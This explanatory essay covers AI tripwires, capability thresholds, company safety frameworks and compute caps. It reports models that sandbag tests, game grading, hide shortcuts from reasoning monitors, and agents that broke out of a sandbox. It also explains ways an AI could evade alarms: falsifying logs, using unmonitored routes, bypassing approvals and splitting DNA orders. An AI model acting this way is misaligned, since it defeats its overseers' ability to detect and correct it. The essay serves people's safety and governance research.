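- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening a moderately resourced state's hacking operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws
- automating or greatly speeding up AI research itself

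Most tests are much easier than the dangerous tasks they are meant to screen for. A model that can't answer questions about chemistry probably can't guide someone through making a chemical weapon, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to give that guidance. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes one, no further test could reassure its developer, who should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability.

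The threshold also has to leave time to respond. Suppose the relevant ability doubles every D months, tests take place every T months, and the safeguards take P months to build. The wire then has to be at or below this fraction of the dangerous level:

2^(−(T + P)/D)

If an ability doubles every four months, tests are four months apart and preparation takes eight months, the threshold has to be set at one eighth of the dangerous level, because the ability can double three times before preparations are complete. If the ability starts doubling every two months, the fraction falls to 1/64, a level existing models may already have passed. Faster progress can therefore make a well-placed threshold useless even if the AI deceives no one.

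*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' published safety policies and scored seven of them at 10% or less on committing to a regular testing schedule. Naver, a South Korean company, commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

### Stepping around the wire

A tripwire on a forbidden act restricts even an AI that detects it, because the AI has to forgo the act to avoid setting it off. This matters because the main objection to tripwires is that a smarter adversary will detect and avoid them, and defenders facing a superintelligence should probably assume that it will detect most of them. If the AI never contacts an unapproved address because that would set off an alarm, the alarm has confined it to the approved ones. By the argument in the previous section, losing an option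 can't improve its best plan.

This reply fails if the AI can perform the act without triggering the sensor, for example by altering the login record or sending data by an unmonitored route. Sensors should therefore measure the act itself, on equipment the AI can't reach. For example, it is hard to falsify a separate device's count of the data passing through a building's only outgoing cable. It is easier to fool a program that reads an AI's messages for signs of bad intentions, because the AI can have such intentions without showing them.

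The objection is also right that an alarm's silence may be weak evidence of safety. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that an AI is looking for a way out. If their alarm would catch a real attempt 90% of the time, a month without an alarm should lower their estimate to about 1%, ignoring false alarms. If the AI is so good at spotting alarms that this one would catch it only 10% of the time, the same month should lower their estimate only to about 9%. Even then, the alarm does no harm unless people treat its silence as proof of safety.

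A tripwire can also catch a system before it is able to hide its misbehaviour. OpenAI's agents could break out of a sandbox in 2026, but not discreetly. They crashed the service they were using and left messages on it for one another. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a similar gap between the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5 to misbehave and its ability to hide it. METR, an organisation that assesses AI models for catastrophic risks, used another AI to review the model's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

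Whether tripwires give early warning depends on the order in which models gain abilities. If models become able to do harm long before they learn to conceal it, early tripwires will catch some of them, and people will have evidence of a problem while they can still deal with it. If concealment comes first, or both abilities arrive in one large jump, there may be no such warning.

### Models that recognise tests

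Both replies can fail when a model recognises a test. An AI that avoids a forbidden connection goes without that connection, but an AI that deliberately fails a hacking test can still hack, and its makers may even apply weaker safeguards because it failed. The reasoning behind easy tests also fails, because a low score shows that a model lacks an ability only if the model was trying.

Underperforming convincingly is hard because the model has to know which abilities its makers are worried about, fail believably on many different tests, and leave no trace of the decision in its written reasoning. Karnofsky's primer recommends having experienced researchers try hard to get a model's best performance, because a model may reveal an ability only when they change the prompt, give it more tools or train it further. This should expose some deliberate underperformance as well as unintentional failure,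 but it becomes less reliable as models get better at working out what the researchers are looking for.

The companies take the problem seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. When Google tempted Gemini 4 Argon to sabotage safety monitoring, the model didn't do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The lack of sabotage is much weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model didn't believe the temptation was real.

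In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July, as Anthropic had claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

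Anthropic deserves credit for letting the review be published without redactions, since it had the right to veto or redact it. The conclusion is still uncomfortable for anyone who relies on tripwires, because the strongest reason for thinking the risk low was that the models couldn't do enough damage, and that reason gets weaker with each more capable model. If the alarms wouldn't detect when models became able to do enough damage, people might keep relying on that reason after it had stopped being true.

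A model may also mistake a real situation for a test and attack real targets, as some of Anthropic's models did in 2026.

### Training against the alarm

Developers can destroy an alarm by training a model not to set it off. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

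Someone who watched only the written reasoning would have thought that more than half of the problem had gone away. Training had penalised open admissions, so the model made fewer of them. It didn't need to be superintelligent or to plan to deceive anyone. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi says that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

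Leaving the alarm out of the training score helps, but developers can still wear it out by retraining until it stays silent. Suppose each training run has a 20% chance of producing a good model, a 10% chance of producing a bad one that doesn't set off the alarm, and a 70% chance of producing a bad one that does. A developer who trains once, and gives up if the alarm goes off, ends up using a bad model 10% of the time. One who keeps starting again until the alarm is silent ends up with a bad model a third of the time:

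0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3

The alarm is equally accurate in both cases, but the response differs, so a commitment should cover what happens after an alarm as well as what counts as one. For example, it could require developers to find the cause before they train again, and to keep a second alarm that they use only once, on the finished model. FAR.AI's argument for using AI helpers only in a final check rests on the same idea.

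### What companies did at their own thresholds

The early company frameworks contained fairly definite rules. OpenAI's, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, allowed only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards to be deployed, and only those rated "high" or below to be developed further. Anthropic committed to pausing deployment and development as needed to keep its safeguards in step with its models' abilities. Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion. If safeguards weren't ready, it would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests.

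Some of these tripwires worked as intended. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people to make weapons. It acted without waiting for proof, as a threshold with a safety margin requires. But Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, say that the parts of the company's policy then in force mainly addressed misuse by humans. They wrote it partly as practice for possible later obligations concerning models that act against their makers' wishes.

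Outsiders can't always tell whether a model has set off a tripwire. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits, although the company had promised to publish such information. Google replied that the model had been through testing before release.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. The median was 18% overall and only 6% for measures against loss of control. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing, and company leaders usually had the final say. A company with a low score isn't necessarily careless, since it may do more in private than it promises in public, but its score means outsiders can't predict what will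 happen when a tripwire is triggered.

Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of two frameworks and found that several commitments had become weaker:

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside tests of safeguards | Commits to them | No longer commits to them |
| xAI, telling law enforcement | Will do so "immediately" | "May" do so |
| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | Gives twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example | Refers only to "historical rates" |
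| Google DeepMind, updating its case that a model is safe | "Will" update it | "May" update it if necessary |
| Google DeepMind, comparison with competitors | No such provision | A small added risk relative to competitors can justify deployment |

The last change is the most worrying because, if every company measures its risk against the others', they can all become less safe without any crossing a threshold. On the other hand, a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It explained its reasons publicly and at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their changes.

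The clearest test came in August 2026, when OpenAI found that its upcoming model Astra might be able to discover and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra and delayed its wider release, according to *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026).

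In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI gave Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as its two reasons for tightening security, increasing its monitoring of written reasoning and doing more alignment research. The new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power, and the company was also rewriting the framework, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI was preparing a broad release in which only a small group of testers would get Astra's strongest hacking tools, according to Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026).

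The tripwire clearly had some effect, since OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence and accepted a delay and a large running cost. But it paused only some of the work, decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and began changing the rules within two weeks of the warning. Rewriting the rules may have been sensible, because nobody had faced this situation before, but it also means people can't judge the response by the old rules alone.

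It has been harder to tell whether models have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold among the changes to the company's policy. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. If an evaluator with extensive access to private data can't say whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold is too vague to trigger a response without a debate.

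Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, to improve safety. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether models score well on alignment tests only because training taught them to game the tests. Cotra worries that people are planning to have outsiders verify companies' claims before there are claims precise enough to verify. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it is similarly unclear what counts as breaking one.

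One proposed remedy for drifting standards is the retroactive if-then commitment, in which developers ask what they would have promised a few years ago and act as if they had promised it. Someone writing in 2020 might have said that development should pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done these things, or come close enough that people can dispute whether they have. Under this proposal, companies should now pause at least until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

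The exercise is a useful check on how far people have got used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. It is a weak tripwire, because nobody set the condition in advance or is bound by it. Critics can choose conditions that models have already met, and developers can reply that people in 2020 knew too little to choose good ones. Researchers might also never agree on the safeguards, which would turn a pause into a ban. Companies could guard against the same drift by publishing dated conditions now that outsiders can check, and by keeping the old versions next to the new ones with a reason for every change.

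## Experiments and approvals that take time whatever the intelligence

An alarm is of little use if the AI can finish its plan before anyone responds. But some plans include steps that take as long for a superintelligence as for anyone else. Cell cultures, for example, need days to grow. Other steps are slow because somebody has to approve them.

Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that restricting what an AI knows and controls protects people better than limiting its intelligence, partly because experiments and approvals take time however intelligent the AI is. Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer, in a field where toxicity tests take weeks to months and clinical trials take years.

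### Separating intelligence from knowledge and control

Luuk defines intelligence as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test, given the same knowledge and computing power. He defines knowledge as the confirmed facts that an agent can look up, and control as the actions it is able and allowed to take. Archimedes was perhaps as brilliant as Einstein, but he had no chance of discovering relativity, because he lived before calculus and the experiments that prompted Einstein's theory.

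Luuk scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1 and combines them:

competence = IKC + KC + C

The first term represents what an agent can do by discovering things, the second what it can do by following known procedures, and the third what it can do through power alone. An agent with full knowledge and a control score of 0.1 has a competence of 0.2 if its intelligence is 0, and 0.3 if its intelligence is 1. Raising its control score to 1 makes it ten times as competent in either case.

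Luuk offers the formula as an accounting device, not a measured law, and control matters most in it largely because of its form. The formula also leaves out how an agent might use intelligence to gain control, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026; Luuk treats that as a separate step. To cause a catastrophe quickly, an AI must already have the necessary knowledge or acquire it quickly, then quickly turn it into control. Experiments can slow its acquisition of knowledge, and approvals can slow its use of that knowledge to gain control.

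### The speed advantage of choosing well

Suppose an agent has a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r would lead to progress. With probability b, the agent picks the best one, which always works. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. The chance that its next test succeeds is therefore b + (1 − b)r. If two agents have skills b₁ and b₂, and every test takes the same time, the first agent's speed advantage is

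M = (b₁ + (1 − b₁)r) / (b₂ + (1 − b₂)r)

With b₁ = 0.9, b₂ = 0.1 and r = 0.1, this is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8. The better chooser needs 1.1 tests on average for each success, and the other needs 5.3. If each test takes 30 days, those averages come to 33 and 158 days, and a perfect chooser would still need 30 days to run one test.

The advantage disappears when every hypothesis is productive, because there are no bad choices to avoid. When productive hypotheses are very rare, it approaches b₁/b₂, which is 9 in this example. Luuk presents this ratio as the most that intelligence can gain, however hard the problem is, but it depends on how well the weaker agent chooses. If b₂ were 0.0009 instead of 0.1, a superintelligent agent could be up to 1,000 times as fast. Nobody knows how well human scientists choose by this measure, so the formula doesn't limit how much faster a superintelligence could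 be than they are. The 30-day minimum is more useful to defenders because it doesn't depend on how good the humans are.

### Six simulated settings

Luuk also simulated agents searching through 100 real hypotheses, usually mixed with a larger number of duds. Some hypotheses become testable only after the agent has confirmed others. Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times and measured how long agents took to find every improvement within their reach. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100:

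| Setting | Ordinary agent (b = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (b = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (b = 1) | Superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, most knowledge available, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 times |
| Digital, most knowledge available, three duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 times |
| Digital, little knowledge, nine duds per real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 times |
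| The same, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, little knowledge, nine duds per real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 times |
| The same, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 times |

In the first two settings, adding duds made the ordinary agent more than four times slower but hardly affected the superintelligent one. A large advantage can therefore result from slower humans rather than a faster AI. For defenders who need time to respond, the AI's own finishing time matters more than the size of its advantage.

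Even the perfect chooser needed 902 time units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. It ran about nine tests in each, so the difference comes mostly from Luuk's assumption that physical tests take 100 times as long. Defenders can't learn from the simulation how many sequential tests a dangerous project would need, or how long each would take. Nine sequential tests would take about six months if each took three weeks, but less than a day if each took an hour.

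### Why approvals cost the faster agent more

A chokepoint is a step that every route to a goal must pass through and that someone else controls. In Luuk's approval scenarios, ten hypotheses that many others depend on take 20 times as long as usual to test in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one, as if the agent had to wait for permission.

In the digital setting, approvals cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage from 8.6 to 2.8 times. They made it almost five times slower, but the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower. The time each agent needed without approvals seems enough to explain this difference. Approvals added 41 units to the superintelligent agent's 10.5 and 56 to the ordinary agent's 90, so the proportional increase was much larger for the superintelligent agent. Luuk offers a more complicated explanation, that the superintelligent agent leaves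 the expensive steps until last.

The superintelligent agent still finished well ahead. Approvals are therefore more useful to people who need time to notice and stop an AI than to people who have to make the same discoveries before it does.

### Assumptions that favour the defenders

In Luuk's simulation, agents cannot evade approvals. If the superintelligent agent found a way around all of them while the ordinary agent obeyed the rules, it would finish in 10.5 units and the ordinary agent in 146. That is an advantage of about 14 times, larger than with no approvals at all. Luuk replies that a superintelligence won't necessarily find a flaw in every system, and that it would also have to get the information and access needed to exploit the flaw and act before anyone responds. This is a fair reply, but it makes the protection depend on how well people have built each approval step. The simulation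 is too pessimistic in one respect, because its approvals only cause delay, whereas a real approver can refuse.

The agents also run one test at a time. With r = 0.1, someone who ran 44 randomly chosen tests at once would have about a 99% chance of at least one success. Luuk answers that running tests in parallel can't shorten a sequence in which each test depends on the result of the last, and that an AI would need a lot of control to run so many laboratories. This seems right, so a project's minimum time depends on its longest chain of dependent tests.

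However, a superintelligence might find a shorter chain. Luuk's agents all confirmed roughly the same number of hypotheses because they had to find every improvement they could reach. A real adversary needs only one route to its goal, and would presumably look for one with few or no slow tests.

The AI might also skip tests. Suppose a plan has nine uncertain steps, and an AI has a 90% chance of being right about each, independently of the others. The whole plan then has a 39% chance of working untested. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the chance is 91%. The AI in the earlier example cooperated unless its chance of success was above 60%. With that threshold, the less accurate AI would have to test some steps first, while the more accurate one could act at once. Experiments therefore delay an AI less as it gets better at predicting their results. Many of the slowest tests in medicine also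 exist to protect patients, and someone making a poison could skip them.

Some work needs no physical test. In *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes guiding an AI model through a theoretical calculation and finishing a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception, but points out that a theorem gives nobody physical control until someone builds something with it. Physicists predicted a particle called the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not confirm its existence until 2012. Luuk also concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster, an effect the simulation leaves out.

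### How much can an AI infer from little evidence?

The delays matter only if the AI needs the experiments. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence might infer so much from little evidence that withholding information from it would be an unreliable safeguard. In a short story that titotal quotes, Yudkowsky made the more extreme claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He thinks people use only a tiny part of the information in what they see.

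titotal, a computational physicist, replies that the necessary information isn't in the video. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times as hard. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To measure this force between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal also shows readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

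The two positions are closer than they seem, because Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be one hypothesis among others, and perhaps not the leading one. An AI may think of the right theory very early and still need an experiment to confirm it.

But titotal concedes that no real AI would be as restricted as the one with the webcam. An AI that has read the scientific literature starts with the results of centuries of experiments, and nobody knows how much more it could infer from them. Einstein had little experimental data when he developed general relativity. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can't make this kind of leap, because they generalise from examples and derive consequences but don't invent new starting assumptions. The example also partly supports Yudkowsky, since at least one person made the leap with very little data.

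In recent tests, AI models could do little of this. As 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an independent researcher trained a model only on text from before 1900 and described puzzling experiments to it. It mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the later idea of light quanta. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave another model simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it produced a different wrong law for each planetary system. Such experiments are hard to run cleanly. A third model, meant to know nothing after 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. The failures are evidence about particular models and training methods, and only weak evidence about a superintelligence.

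### Outcomes that nobody can predict

Chaos sets a firmer limit on inference. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so predictions soon become useless unless the starting measurements were perfect. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather forecasts, which are fairly good for the next few days but after about ten days are worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place.

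Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates the limit for a ball bouncing between three round discs. If the discs have a radius R of 2 cm and are L = 5 cm apart, each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by at least 2L/R, which is 5. After N bounces,

error ≥ 5ᴺ × starting error

If the starting error is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a disc's radius, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. A starting error of a millimetre grows that large after two bounces. Measuring the ball ten million times as precisely extends the prediction by only ten bounces, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring it much more precisely than that.

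Heninger concludes that chaos also limits how well anyone can play pinball. But he acknowledges that skilled players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps where its path is predictable. They need to predict the ball only until they next touch it. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. A reader replies, similarly, that the AI could choose a plan that works in any weather.

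Chaos rules out plans that need a long chain of exact predictions with no chance to correct them. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives an example in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes its guard's tone with the next person, starting a chain of events that ends with factories building deadly nanomachines. No intelligence could plan that, but an AI that could watch the guard's reactions and try again would have much better prospects.

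The same research group suspects that chaos in the brain makes people harder to manipulate, because even a perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original within about a second. But people may be controllable even when they aren't predictable, as AI Impacts also notes. Without knowing exactly what a person will do, a manipulator can use an approach that works on most people, or adjust it as the conversation goes on.

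### Does long-range planning reward intelligence?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a similar argument about strategy in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. The further ahead people try to predict, the less a sophisticated model improves on a rule of thumb, so they expect superhuman AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They think the contest that matters is between an AI with its own long-term plans and humans who use AI for short-term tasks, and they don't think the AI with its own plans would have an insurmountable advantage.

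Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. They argue that if intelligence were the key to long-range decisions, leaders would come from the very top of the range.

This is weak evidence about superintelligence. The scores compare people with one another, and companies may accept a slightly lower score in return for charisma, as AI Impacts points out. AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence helps less in chaotic settings, but not that the gain falls to nearly zero. It also doubts that humans with narrow AI helpers could compete with a superintelligence. One commenter on the essay adds that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works.

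The argument also has little bearing on the start of a conflict. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people at hacking, where an attacker can try something and see the result within seconds. An AI might be too poor at planning years ahead to run the world well and still be able to escape from a badly secured computer.

### Approval steps in the real world

Orders for custom DNA fit Luuk's model fairly well. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades someone to mix what arrives in the post. The laboratory needs time to make a physical product, and it can check the customer and the sequence before shipping. If the first design fails, the AI has to place another order and wait for it to arrive.

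An AI can avoid these checks if any supplier doesn't make them or if it can get access to a machine of its own. It might use a trusted customer's account, or divide an order between several companies so that none of them sees a dangerous sequence. A more capable AI would also need fewer orders. If each order takes two weeks, getting the design right on the first attempt instead of the tenth cuts the wait from 20 weeks to two.

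Purely digital steps fit the model less well. Luuk admits that approvals may come too late for bank transfers made at machine speed, or for changes to cloud computers that anyone with the right password can make. The paper proposes to "put physics in the loop", for example by requiring several people with physical keys to authorise a critical action. Operators could also impose a waiting period on large transfers. Both measures also slow legitimate users, and Luuk expects commercial pressure to remove them.

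A delay also helps only if somebody uses it. If nobody examines a suspicious DNA order during a one-week hold, the laboratory ships the same DNA a week later.

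## Limits on how fast and how far AI capability grows

Governments and companies can also slow or cap the growth of AI capability before a superintelligence exists. Their opponents at that stage are other companies and states, which are about as capable as they are. The case against preparing depends on an adversary whose plans the defenders can't foresee, so it applies only weakly here. Loopholes, cheating and lobbying can still defeat regulators, but these are familiar problems.

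This advantage is temporary. Companies already use AI in their research and could ask it for ways around a limit. If somebody builds a superintelligence anyway, a limit on training will do little to contain it. The value of a limit therefore depends on how long it keeps the capability gap small.

### Counting chips and watching what they do

Most plans start with computer chips, which are a natural chokepoint. They are physical objects, the largest training runs need enormous numbers of them, and only a few dozen advanced factories make them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe the measures a government would need. All three work at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. Put together, the main measures would work roughly like this:

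1. Manufacturers and distributors report where they send AI chips, and where they sent them in the past.
2. Owners keep the chips in registered data centres, where inspectors count them.
3. Inspectors monitor what the chips are doing, for example by taking measurements from outside. They can also limit the speed of the connections between chips, which makes it harder to train one large model on many of them.
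4. The law sets a threshold on the computation used to train a model, and anyone who wants to go above it needs permission.
5. If something goes wrong, the authorities can order a halt and switch the chips off.

Inspectors don't have to find every chip to enforce a legal cap on training compute. Suppose the cap is 10²⁷ operations per training run, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Reaching the cap would take about 29 million chip-days, which is 290,000 chips running for 100 days, or a smuggler's 1,000 chips running for 79 years.

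Barnett and colleagues also grade how ready the technology is. "High" means that there are no technical hurdles, "medium" that much work remains, and "low" that nobody has even a working prototype:

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through suppliers | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Setting a threshold on training computation | High |
| Monitoring or restricting chips at the data centre | High |
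| Gathering AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Setting thresholds on capabilities | Medium |
| Chips that prove their own location | Low |
| Chips that enforce the rules themselves | Low |
| Monitoring by software alone | Low |
| Monitoring consumer computers | Low |

A measure can be technically ready and still fail in practice. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chips that had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier claim to Bloomberg that he had counted every chip sent to Megaspeed. A tracking system that relies on the seller's own count is weak, and governments could fix this with existing technology.

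A training threshold also does not control a dangerous model that already exists. The authorities would have to restrict who can run that model and who can train it further.

### How better methods wear down a fixed cap

A cap on computation weakens as developers learn to do more with the same amount. If methods become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a fixed cap C allows as much as

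C × gᵗ

would have allowed at the start. With g = 3, the same computation does the work of three times as much after one year, nine times after two and 81 times after four. The smuggler with 1,000 chips, who would have needed 79 years, could then match the original run in just under one.

If a dangerous model needs m times as much computation as the cap allows, the cap keeps it out of reach for

ln m / ln g years

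A hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years if efficiency triples every year, and two years if it rises tenfold.

If regulators compensated by cutting the cap to a third of its value every year, after eight years it would equal what 44 chips can compute in 100 days. Inspectors could not check every building that might hold that many chips.

Efficiency may grow more slowly than this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, and a hundredfold margin would last a little over seven years. However, they measured only the first stage of training and used fairly easy tests, and companies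 may have better methods that they haven't published. Because most of the gain came from data, a ban on research into model designs would not affect the larger source of progress.

One of Barnett and colleagues' proposals is to stop making new AI chips. They cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Chip factories are large, expensive and fragile, so rival states could easily verify that production had stopped. Barnett and colleagues think a halt might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without restrictions on existing chips or on research. That seems too optimistic unless efficiency gains slow down a great deal. If efficiency tripled every year, after ten years the existing chips would do the work of 59,000 times as many today.

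### OpenAI's loss record

New data published in November 2026 suggest that caps on computation alone could wear out much faster than past trends imply. The data concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in position i, its loss over n tokens is

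loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times faster.

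A cap on computation would have blocked only the part of this fall that came from larger training runs, and it's unclear how large that part was. Suppose, as an extreme case, that larger runs contributed nothing. If the old trend was equivalent to doubling computation every year, and each doubling lowers the loss by the same amount, the new trend would be equivalent to about seven doublings a year. A hundredfold margin would then last 11 months instead of more than six years.

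A more ordinary explanation for the break is that the old trend was unusually flat, which makes the new one look steeper. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2's loss was hardly better than GPT-4's almost three years earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then also use computing power it had built up. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

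The factor of seven is therefore a poor basis for forecasts. But gw's explanation isn't reassuring about caps either, because it means years of progress can build up without showing in a company's models and then appear in them within months.

### Capping loss or capability instead

A cap on computation weakens as training methods improve, because a better method reaches a lower loss with the same computation. A cap on loss doesn't weaken in this way. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed such a cap in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) when he released the data. Under his proposal, companies would not cross "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

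The proposal's main gap is that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December in response to OpenAI's. He supports shared measures but lists drawbacks that a complete system would have to address. One, in Lorica's summary, is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

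This gap could defeat the whole approach. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that further training could already turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Those AI researchers could probably build even smarter systems without any human company breaking the cap on loss. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a first standard that people could extend to later stages of training.

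Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, so is its loss. The model would get the worst possible score despite being highly capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one or disagree about whether an unusual training method counted as manipulation.

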